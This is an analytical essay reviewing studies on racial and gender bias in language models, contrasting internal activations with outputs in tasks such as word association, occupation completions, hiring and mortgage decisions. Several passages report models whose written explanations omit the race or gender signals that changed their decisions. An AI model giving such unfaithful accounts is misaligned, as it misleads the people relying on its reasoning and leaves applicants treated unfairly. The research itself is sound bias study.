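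The difference in model size is a more serious problem. The tuned 70B model gave biased answers to 8.1% of explicit prompts, but the tuned 8B model did so for 61.1%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger models generally being safer. But the patching and the interventions used the 8B model, which shows little of the resistance to explicit bias that the guardrails should explain. According to the patching scores, it represents race more strongly in explicit prompts than in implicit ones, yet it still gives biased answers to most explicit prompts. Either its guardrails are weak or representing race isn't enough to activate them. Patching the 70B model would show whether the explanation holds in a model with low explicit bias.

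Another possible explanation is that tuned models respond to the form of the question. Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses bias mainly when a prompt looks like a bias test. They cite Grok 4.1, which seldom refused and gave stereotyped answers on both direct and indirect tasks. An agreement scale about black and white looks more like a bias test than a word-sorting task does. But form alone can't explain why the 70B model's score fell from 91.4% to 38.5% when names replaced the two words in the same sorting task, and Sun's explanation better accounts for that drop.

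### Bias about people or about colors

If the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colors, its 91.4% score may have a lexical confound, reflecting associations with colors rather than people. Much English writing associates black with mourning and darkness, so a model could learn to pair the word with "tragic" without associating "tragic" with Black people.

People show a similar pattern. In *Judgment is not color blind*, Kareklas, Brunel and Coulter (2013) gave 219 Americans a reaction-time test with black and white geometric shapes. White and African American participants both favored white shapes. They responded faster when white shared a key with pleasant words than when black did, by averages of 0.68 and 0.23 standard deviations respectively. In a later experiment, color preferences also predicted scores on a reaction-time test of racial preference. The guilt stereotype has a similar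 problem, because *The Color of Sin* reports that people name the color of a word faster when immoral words appear in black and moral ones in white.

This confound may affect language models more than people. The original tests of racial attitudes showed people photographs of faces, but Bai and colleagues used the words "black" and "white" instead when they adapted the tests for language models. Their supplementary results support this concern. On their scale from −1 to 1, eight models averaged 0.705 for pleasant and unpleasant words and 0.487 each for guilt and weapons. With names that suggest race, the average was −0.027, not significantly different from zero. "Light" and "dark", which can also describe things other than people, scored 0.781. In one example answer, the model assigned "wallet" to black along with the weapons and "ice cream" to white, which fits the usual colors of those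 objects.

Apsel and Jones found that the word association task can also produce a bias score when no social groups are involved. They used words that tend to appear in positive or negative contexts but that people do not rate as more or less pleasant. When the models answered without written reasoning, they matched these words to positive and negative words in the expected direction. A high score on this task therefore does not by itself show that a model holds a stereotype about people.

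Both explanations predict a low score with names, so that result can't distinguish between them. If Sun and colleagues are right, names make the model represent race, and its safety training then suppresses the racial association. If the high scores come from color, names remove the color association, and there may be no racial association to suppress. The interventions can't distinguish between the explanations either, since changing the sense from color to race should lower the score in both cases. The base model's score with names would help, but the text gives only the tuned model's. If the base model strongly linked Black names with negative words and the tuned model did not, suppression would be the better explanation.

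Sun and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count an answer as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, regardless of what produced it. By that standard, pairing "black" with "guilty" is biased even if the model represents "black" as a color. This standard is reasonable for judging text that people will read, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that tuning increased an association between Black people and guilt. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that language models associate the color black with negative concepts, and leave the cause to future work.

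The confound does not rule out racial bias in the models. In one version of Bai's decision task, the same eight models recommended people for jobs, with accents indicating their race. The score for Black people was 0.845, where 0.5 is neutral. This result can't come from the color sense of "black". *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) offers evidence from activations. It used sparse autoencoders, which divide activations into many features, on hospital discharge summaries. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to mentions of African Americans, but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

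### Evidence from other models

No direct replication of the race-blindness result seems to exist, but related studies test parts of it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race on three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for Black people most strongly promoted forms of the word "black", including the Chinese character. Neurons aligned with this direction also promoted words such as "African", "Jamaica" and "Jazz". In Qwen2.5-7B, one such neuron promoted a Chinese word specifically for the color. These tuned models therefore still represent race, but parts of that representation overlap with color. A question that forces a choice between the two could miss this. Hu and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether tuning caused the overlap.

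Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied when newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic apply fairness rules. In their game, another participant reports the color of a chip, and the model estimates how likely the report is to be true. An estimate of exactly 0.5 makes the report worthless. In English, one of OpenAI's models mentioned race in 65% of its explanations for giving 0.5 to a "Black" participant. In Spanish, OpenAI's models never mentioned race for "negro" but mentioned it in 70% of cases for "afrodescendiente". This fits Sun's idea that fairness training responds to only some ways of referring to a group.

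But the same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about making models represent race more strongly. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's smaller model gave a noncommittal estimate of 0.5 for 46% of Black participants and 9% of white ones. In its other estimates, it trusted Black participants slightly more, with an average of 0.85 compared with 0.81. Across all cases, Black participants averaged 0.69 and white ones 0.78, although all reports were equally reliable. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5 never gave 0.5. The models' explanations also don't reliably reveal the cause. OpenAI's smaller model gave an estimate of 0.5 for 67% of "Indigenous" participants but mentioned their identity in only 3% of its explanations.

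## Gender and occupations before and after fine-tuning against bias

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) used the same neutral prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", to measure gender bias in a model's activations and in its output. This avoids a mismatch between prompts that complicates many comparisons. Studying occupations also avoids the confound of words like "black", which can refer to a color, because "nurse" and "electrician" have no such second sense. They conclude that fine-tuning against gender bias mostly controls what a model writes and leaves the underlying associations in place.

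### Prompts, models and training data

Each prompt combines one of six neutral descriptions of a person, such as "Someone I know", with an item from a list. The researchers expected gender stereotypes for 14 professions and 16 sports, and used 12 birth months, 11 languages, 10 diseases and 11 favorite colors as controls. If "My friend has asthma" led to as much bias as "My friend is a nurse", the scores would be measuring something other than gender stereotypes.

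The study compared Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B before and after extra training against gender bias. The paper calls the versions before this training "base", although developers had already tuned them to follow instructions.

For that training, the researchers adapted more than 12,000 examples from the GenderAlign dataset and four standard bias tests: WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given completion for each prompt. The models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.013.

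### The expressed score

Each model wrote 60 short completions per item, ten for each description. A larger Llama model labelled every completion female, male or neutral, with instructions to rely on explicit signs such as "she" or "mother" and to ignore names and stereotypes. If $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ count the three labels for item $e$, its expressed score is

$$\text{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}.$$

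A score of 1 means every completion described a woman, and −1 means every completion described a man. Llama's score for "electrician" was −0.90 before fine-tuning and −0.17 after. The invented counts below would produce these scores.

| Completions about an electrician | Female | Male | Neutral | Score | Men among gendered completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3 | 57 | 0 | −0.90 | 95% |
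| After, if the model avoids gender | 0 | 10 | 50 | −0.17 | 100% |
| After, if the model evens out gender | 25 | 35 | 0 | −0.17 | 58% |

In the last two rows, one model rarely mentions gender but always makes the electrician a man when it does, while the other always mentions gender and chooses men only slightly more often than women. Bouchouchi and colleagues deliberately treat neutral completions like an even split, because they define bias as a preference for one gender. As a result, the score doesn't show whether a model has a weaker preference or avoids pronouns. Completions became more neutral overall after the fine-tuning, so avoidance probably explains at least part of the drop in the score.

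To score a whole list, such as the professions, they measure how far its items lie from their average $\mu$:

$$\text{polarization}=\operatorname*{mean}_{e}\frac{\lvert\text{bias}(e)-\mu\rvert}{1+\lvert\mu\rvert}.$$

If a list contained only "nurse" at 0.8 and "electrician" at −0.9, $\mu$ would be −0.05. Each item would be 0.85 away from it, and the polarization would be 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. Subtracting the average removes any general tendency to write "he", so the measure captures differences between professions and not a shortage of women. A model that made every person a man would have a polarization of 0.

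### The latent score and its baseline

The internal measure starts from a gender direction $v$ at each layer, which the researchers computed from pairs such as "woman" and "man". They took the mean difference between the two sides and adjusted it to give less weight to directions along which the pairs disagree. An item's latent score is its average projection over the six descriptions $p$:

$$s(e)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{p}h_{p,e}\cdot v.$$

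Here $h_{p,e}$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. In "My friend is a nurse", that token belongs to "nurse", and the model's completion begins right after it. The latent polarization of a list is the standard deviation of its items' scores divided by the average length of the activations:

$$S=\frac{\operatorname{std}_e\, s(e)}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,e}\lVert h_{p,e}\rVert}.$$

The division makes layers more comparable, because later layers tend to have longer activations. As a baseline, the researchers drew 200 random directions at each layer, computed $S$ for each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They count a gender score above this range as real polarization.

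### What changed after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, Llama nearly always made nurses and secretaries women, and electricians and butchers men. In all three models, expressed polarization was highest for professions, followed by sports, and much lower for the controls. Fine-tuning brought the scores for professions and sports close to those for the controls, though less so in Mistral.

The activations changed less. At layer 20 of the original Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" lay toward the female end of the direction, and "electrician" and "programmer" toward the male end. Latent polarization was well above the random baseline for professions and sports and close to it for the controls. After fine-tuning, polarization for professions and sports fell but stayed above the baseline. The title's "Not Encoded" is too strong, since the encoded bias shrank as well.

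The researchers also ranked the items by latent score and by expressed score and correlated the two rankings. In the original Llama, the correlation was high for professions from the earliest layers on and near zero for the controls. The correlation for professions was only slightly lower in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's latent scores predicted the original model's output about as well as the original's own latent scores did.

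Bouchouchi and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning controls the model's output without changing its internal knowledge. But a ranking can stay the same even when most of the association is gone. If the latent scores of "nurse", "teacher" and "electrician" shrank from 2, 1 and −2 to 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, their rank correlation with the original output would not change. Latent polarization is better evidence that a gap remains, because it measures the size of the differences.

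The high correlation in the earliest layers suggests that part of the result simply reflects the gender associations of individual words. An early activation contains little besides the word itself, and even static embeddings associate "nurse" with women. Fine-tuning on bias tests is unlikely to change that association. Comparing the latent scores with gender scores from a static embedding would show how much the later layers add.

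### Removing the gender direction

To test whether the original and fine-tuned models use the association, the researchers ablated the gender direction at every layer and token while each model wrote. They had asked the fine-tuned model to describe the person in line with the gender roles of the 1950s.

| Llama, professions | Expressed polarization |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 |
| Original model, direction ablated | 0.08 |
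| Fine-tuned model, asked for 1950s gender roles | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked for 1950s gender roles, direction ablated | 0.11 |

These large effects show that the direction matters for the output, but ablation may have removed more than the stereotype. The direction comes from words such as "woman" and "she", so removing it might leave a model less able to write about gender in general. Since neutral completions count as unbiased, such damage would look like successful debiasing.

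*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides direct evidence for this concern in Llama 3.1 8B. Veloso and Schütze compared factual gender, such as the link between "woman" and "she", with stereotyped gender, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The part that predicted a nurse's gender from the stereotype also fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most important for stereotyped predictions made factual predictions much worse too, and bias tests that ignore factual gender can miss this damage.

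Ablating the gender direction at every layer and token also leaves it unclear where the model uses the association. Ablation would remove the pronoun even if the model linked nurses to women in some other part of the activation and wrote to the gender direction only when it was about to choose "she". Ablating only at the word "nurse" would be a more specific test, as would checking whether the ablated model still follows "My sister" with "she".

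### Language exercises and bedtime stories

The researchers then gave Llama two more realistic tasks with the same 14 professions. In one, which involved short reading texts for English learners, fine-tuning cut expressed polarization from 0.28 to 0.08, but latent polarization stayed well above the baseline. The fine-tuned model's latent scores still matched the original model's output, but their correlation with the fine-tuned model's own output fell considerably.

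Fine-tuning did not reduce expressed bias in bedtime stories, and latent polarization and the correlations remained high throughout. Ablating the gender direction reduced the bias in both tasks, so that direction contributes to bias in stories as well.

The published examples suggest a reason for the difference. Before fine-tuning, a reading text about a librarian introduced "Emily", who "works in a library". After fine-tuning, the text described librarians in general and called them "they". A story usually needs a particular character, and the fine-tuned model's story about a nurse was about a woman named Emma. The model may have learned to avoid gender when a general description is enough, but not when it has to invent a person. One example of each kind can't establish this, but counting gendered completions separately from neutral ones would test it.

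The training examples are also more like the first tests than like stories. WinoBias, for instance, consists of sentences about people in various occupations, including a secretary. Good results on short completions could therefore come partly from familiarity with the format.

### Why earlier studies found weak correlations

Bouchouchi and colleagues contrast their high correlations with the results of two earlier studies. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased, then used them to train systems that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In most conditions, the embedding's WEAT score had either no correlation or a negative correlation with the system's bias. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*,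 Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found few significant positive correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics.

One explanation is that these studies measured the two kinds of bias on different material. A WEAT score for career and family words may have little to do with errors on tweets. With shared prompts, both measures concern the same profession in the same sentence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the clearest positive correlations came from the pronoun task, which uses career words much like those in WEAT. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated their analysis with words from the output tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech.

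The best support comes from *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), which compared how easily a probe could extract gender from activations with how much bias appeared when predicting people's occupations from biographies. The probe measure explained 56.7% of the variation in output bias when both measures used the biographies, and 2.5% when the probe measure used WinoBias sentences instead.

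Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) calculated the higher figure in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* after retraining the models' final layer on the original, biased data. Before retraining, the figure was only 20.2%. The internal measure therefore predicted how much bias would return better than it predicted how much the models currently showed. In one case, training on gender-balanced data had lowered an output bias score from 0.76 to 0.32, and retraining the final layer raised it to 0.70. This supports the idea that debiasing can be superficial, although retraining on biased data can also add bias.

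Using the same dataset for two bias measures doesn't always make them correlate. When Cao and colleagues did this for two measures of racial stereotypes, the correlation moved only from −0.18 to 0.02. Matching the kind of bias made more difference in one comparison, for gender. When they replaced general unpleasant words with toxic ones in an internal measure, its correlation with toxic output rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

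A second explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. Goldfarb-Tarrant and Cao tested whether models or embeddings with more internal bias also have more biased output. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether the professions that lean female inside one model also lean female in its output. These tests can give different results. Suppose the internal gap between "nurse" and "electrician" is 2 in model A and 1 in model B, and the gap in the output is 0.1 times the internal gap in A and equal to it in B. The output gaps are then 0.2 and 1. In both models, "nurse" leans female internally and in the output, but model A has the larger internal gap and the smaller output gap. The original and fine-tuned versions of Llama likewise rank the professions similarly but express very different amounts of bias.

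Within a model, correlations across occupations are also often high when both measures use output. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers with the answers they wrote when prompted. Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every model. High correlations within a model don't refute the earlier finding that internal bias is a poor guide to which model behaves worse.

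Internal and output tests do not always need to share prompts. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning moved social groups toward positive or negative sentences inside a model. To compare versions of the model, it described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. The shift correlated with the change in output bias in 15 of 18 settings, although the output tests used other prompts. The correlation reached 0.84 in absolute value when fine-tuning changed all the weights. It was less consistent with LoRA, the lighter method that Bouchouchi and colleagues used, and almost zero for Gemma in one test. Measuring change from a common starting model may therefore matter as much as sharing prompts.

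The correlation also depends on the task. "My friend is a nurse" gives a model little besides the profession from which to infer gender, so a strong correlation is more likely. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on tasks with more information. When asked to infer the social status of people with Chilean surnames, seven models assigned a significantly higher probability of high status to elite surnames than to common ones. But when the models assessed applicants with identical qualifications, elite surnames brought no consistent advantage. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation between the association and the decision was 0.065. The study measured associations by prompting the models instead of reading their activations, but it shows that a stereotyped association can have little effect on a model's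 decisions.

### Few professions and an easy baseline

Fourteen professions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.93. The list also includes very strongly stereotyped jobs, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with jobs like accountant, editor and pharmacist.

The near-zero correlations for the controls are less informative than they look. If 20% of a disease's completions are female, 20% male and the rest neutral, its expected score is zero, but with 60 completions the measured score typically differs from zero by about 0.08 by chance. The ranking of ten such diseases would be mostly noise, so hardly any internal measure could predict it.

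Random directions are a weak baseline because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any given one is about 0.016, so a random direction captures little of any particular difference between professions. A direction that separates health care from manual trades would probably beat this baseline too. The months and diseases would probably score low on that direction, as they do on the gender direction.

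*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters for steering. The researchers scaled the directions so that they all disturbed unrelated text about equally. Their direction, meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to flatter users, had an effect of 4.23. Among ordinary random directions, 95% had effects below 2.35. That threshold was 3.84 for random directions within the eight main dimensions of variation, and 4.12 for directions built from the same training pairs with randomly reversed signs. Four of the 320 directions with reversed signs had larger effects than the real one.

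A similar test for gender could randomly swap the two sides of pairs such as "woman" and "man" before averaging them. This baseline might be too strict because the swapped directions can still resemble the real one. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. Adding directions for other differences between professions, such as pay or workplace, would also be useful.

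The ablation results also need such a comparison. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes an equal number of random directions as a control. But *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that removing one random direction takes away almost nothing of any given concept, so the result mostly reflects how many dimensions the space has. Removing a direction for pay or workplace would be a stricter control, and would show whether the fall from 0.44 to 0.08 is specific to gender.

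### What the 1950s request tests

The fine-tuned Llama scores 0.39 under the 1950s request, close to the original's 0.44. Bouchouchi and colleagues describe this as reactivating suppressed bias, but the request is to write as people typically spoke then, "reflecting common gender roles of the time", which a historian without any sexist views could do. The result shows that the model retains information about the stereotypes and can use it on request, but it doesn't show that the model accepts them.

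This distinction appears in some of the published completions. One describes boxing as "a sport traditionally associated with masculinity", which reports a stereotype. Another, about someone born in January, explains that people at the time expected women to do domestic work. The instruction can also introduce gender where the item suggests none, as when a friend who likes blue becomes a woman who "takes care of her family well".

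The researchers also made the 1950s request only to the fine-tuned model and compared the result with the original model's ordinary completions. If the original model scored 0.8 under the same request, fine-tuning would have halved the effect, and a return to 0.39 would not mean that the association was intact. Asking both models for 1950s roles, and for an imagined society with the roles reversed, would help separate a surviving association from the ability to follow instructions. The bedtime stories are better evidence of a practical problem, because the model made gendered choices there without being asked for stereotypes.

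It is also unclear whether preference tuning, which compares two completions instead of rewarding one, would have the same effect. The original models had already been through general instruction tuning and still made nearly every electrician a man, so that training had evidently not hidden this association. Sivakumar and colleagues found something similar in Mistral and Falcon, where biases across occupations correlated at more than 0.98 between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Researchers could test preference tuning directly by training two copies of a model on the same examples, one with each method, and comparing their latent scores. For DPO, the neutral completion would be preferred to the stereotyped one.

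## Judgements of competence that differ inside the model but not in its answers

A model answering a question may also estimate how much the user already knows. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this estimate in the activations of three tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They report that the estimate changes with a user's race, gender and income even where the models' answers hardly change. In Bouchouchi's study, fine-tuning shrank a gender gap more in the output than in the activations. Fuentes and Mueller go further and argue that a model can be biased even when tests of its output find no gap.

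### The expertise direction and the reading level

The researchers wrote one set of sentences in the voice of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in the voice of beginners, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", without naming a profession in any of them. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, then subtracted the mean for the beginner sentences from the mean for the expert sentences to get an expertise direction. A prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last token's activation onto this direction.

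To measure the output, they used reading level, because people tend to speak more simply to listeners who they think know less. Their reading level $L$ is the average of two standard formulas. The Dale–Chall score depends mostly on the share of words that fourth graders would not know. The other is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. For a text with an average of $w$ words per sentence and $s$ syllables per word, it is

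$$0.39w+11.8s-15.59.$$

An answer with 100 words, 160 syllables and five sentences scores 11.1. Splitting the same words into ten sentences lowers the score to 7.2. On a set of texts that teachers use with English learners, $L$ averaged 8.80 for the elementary versions and 10.69 for the advanced ones.

Fuentes and Mueller use a causal diagram in which facts about the user affect the expertise score, which in turn affects the answer and its reading level. They treat profession, education and whether the user is a child or an adult as relevant to expertise. They treat race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, because these shouldn't change a rational assessment of someone whose profession and education are already known. They define a model as biased if an irrelevant fact changes either the expertise score or the reading level.

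### Career questions from different users

GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 professions. The researchers followed each question with a demographic fact about the user, either alone or with a profession, as in "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". They averaged the results for each group over 10,000 answers of up to 100 tokens.

The expertise direction passed several basic checks. Adding it to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered it. For nearly all professions, users scored higher when their profession was relevant to the question than when it was unrelated. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who never attended college in every model except Gemma-2-2B. Some of the effect of profession could come from matching topics, though, since the word "developer" fits a question about code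 better than "nurse" does.

The scores also differed between demographic groups, but often not in the direction that stereotypes predict. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income, Hispanic and Black users had high scores, and White men scored considerably lower than other combinations of race and gender.

The wording may explain part of this. When the prompt gives only a demographic fact, the researchers read the score right after the demographic word, so the word itself could shift the score. Adding "I'm left-handed" to the questions would be a useful control, like the birth months and favorite colors in Bouchouchi's study.

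It is also unclear how many of the differences are real. Fuentes and Mueller stress in the text that expertise scores respond to race and gender, but the caption to their main chart says they found no significant differences between genders or races. That statement may refer only to reading levels, although the caption covers both measures. They do report significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, three models and several pairs of groups, chance alone would produce some of these.

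A prompt that gives only the user's income doesn't control for profession or education, which both correlate with income. A lower expertise score for a low-income user could therefore be a reasonable guess, like a lower score for someone who never attended college. Prompts that also name a profession are a fairer test, although they still don't specify education. Naming a relevant profession usually narrowed the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

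The reading levels don't fit the causal diagram well either. They differed by income in all three models, with more complex answers for high-income users in most professions. But in Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores. Similarly, the tuned models wrote slightly more complex answers for Asian users, who scored low on expertise in Gemma-2-2B. If the expertise score drove these differences, users with higher scores would get more complex answers. Some other part of the model must be responsible, at least in the cases where they don't.

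Fuentes and Mueller also compared the tuned models with their base versions. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the groups much the same, with exceptions such as lower scores for White users in Gemma-2-9B. The gap in reading level between high- and low-income users appeared only after tuning, so tuning seems to have added this difference to the output rather than hidden one.

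### Hiring decisions

In the second test, the researchers asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job. They used 111 résumés, each in four versions with names that suggest a Black or White man or woman. They first steered the models along the expertise direction derived from the earlier sentences.

| Hiring rate | Direction added | No steering | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
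| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

A direction derived from short sentences about studying a topic therefore affects a quite different decision. They also built a direction for hiring itself from pairs of relevant and irrelevant résumés, and subtracting it cut Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. This is less surprising, because they had chosen the layer and token where the direction most increased the preference for "Yes" over "No".

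Steering shows the effect of a large change to an activation. To see whether ordinary variation matters, we can compare the scores of the candidates the unsteered models accepted and those they rejected with the scores of the four demographic groups.

| Average expertise score | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected candidates | 34.84 | 67.09 | 0.17 |
| Accepted candidates | 35.07 | 67.46 | 0.16 |
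| Lowest and highest group | 34.91 and 35.07 | 67.01 and 67.28 | 0.163 and 0.167 |

Accepted candidates scored slightly higher on the expertise direction than rejected ones in the Gemma models, but slightly lower in Llama. Llama's ordinary decisions therefore don't seem to follow this direction, even though steering along it changes them. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. But Llama rejected only 21 of the 444 applications, and since each résumé appears four times, the reversed pattern may come from as few as six résumés.

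The paper's appendix reports no significant differences between groups in hiring rates or expertise scores, even though the gaps between groups in the Gemma models are about 70% as large as the gaps between accepted and rejected candidates. The main text contradicts the appendix by concluding that the internal signals differ across groups while the hiring rates do not. The hiring test therefore doesn't provide an example of the pattern claimed in the paper's title, and the evidence for that pattern has to come from the career questions.

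The absence of a gap in hiring rates is also weak evidence. Gemma-2-2B accepted 50.5% of Black men and 46.8% of Black women, a difference of four résumés. The 95% confidence interval around each rate extends about nine points either way. These intervals treat the groups as separate samples, but the résumés are the same, so counting only those whose outcome changed with the name would have been a more sensitive test.

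Larger tests find gaps that this one would miss. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every newer model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for race or gender.

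### Realistic details that bring out a gap

The résumés in the hiring test come from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps between groups after changing the prompt. With a simple screening prompt that included one of four instructions against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

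The table shows how much more often four open models recommended Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model recommended White candidates more often.

| Advantage of Black candidates, in points | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details and internal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
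| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

When given the details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points. Every substantial gap that appeared when details were added favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Removing the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page left gaps of similar size, so that language does not seem to explain them. Details about General Motors and Palantir had a similar effect.

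Even when the résumés were anonymous, the open models favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned alumni networks from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those that mentioned networks from Georgetown and Emory. Asking for brief reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded very selective hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

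For the internal editing, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial examples. Instead of ablating each direction $u$, they set every activation's projection score on it to $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

If White candidates average 3 along the race direction $u$ and Black candidates average 5, the edit sets every activation's value along $u$ to the midpoint, 4. The researchers did this at every layer and token. It cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all their tests, including those that used colleges instead of names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

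Removing the race and gender information closed the gaps, so the models must have been using it, at least in the detailed prompts. But the edit did more than even out the groups. With the Meta details, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%, which is higher than the original rate for either White candidates (about 48%) or Black candidates (about 59%).

These experiments offer the best support for taking hidden differences seriously, since a simple test missed a gap that appeared after an ordinary change of prompt. But the experiments don't show that reading activations would have predicted the gap. Karvonen and Marks tried this and saw a suggestive link between race and gender features under the simple prompt and the size of the later gap. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict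 which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. The gap also ran against the usual stereotype, so tuning may have created it, and probably wasn't covering up an old prejudice.

### Equal mortgage approvals and unequal activations

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gives a clearer example of nearly equal outputs with different activations. In this preliminary paper, two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White people. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers, then almost disappeared at the last one.

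To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in some middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for White-sounding names into denials. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on applications with Black-sounding names. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry reversed, and approvals for Black-sounding names were the easiest to overturn. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable result because steering made its answers incoherent.

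The natural difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so adding 40 times that difference is a very large push. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the steering with differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. Scaling both kinds of difference to the same length would show whether race matters or only the strength of the push.

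A large push to a model's activations can also make the model work in an unusual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, it can activate parts of the network that ordinary text never activates, and these may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

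How often this happens is uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for it in models performing simple grammar tasks. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one test from which the researchers had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to matter. The problem is therefore a reason to prefer small interventions, but not to dismiss all steering results.

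### Does an internal difference count as bias?

By Fuentes and Mueller's definition, a model has made an unfair judgement if race changes its estimate of someone's competence, whether or not the difference shows in its answer. They also argue that developers should look for these hidden differences before they reach the output. Steering along the expertise direction can change answers and hiring decisions, and other research has found that hostile prompts or further training can bring back behaviour that tuning had suppressed. Fuentes and Mueller say hidden differences could in theory return in the same way, but they did not test this.

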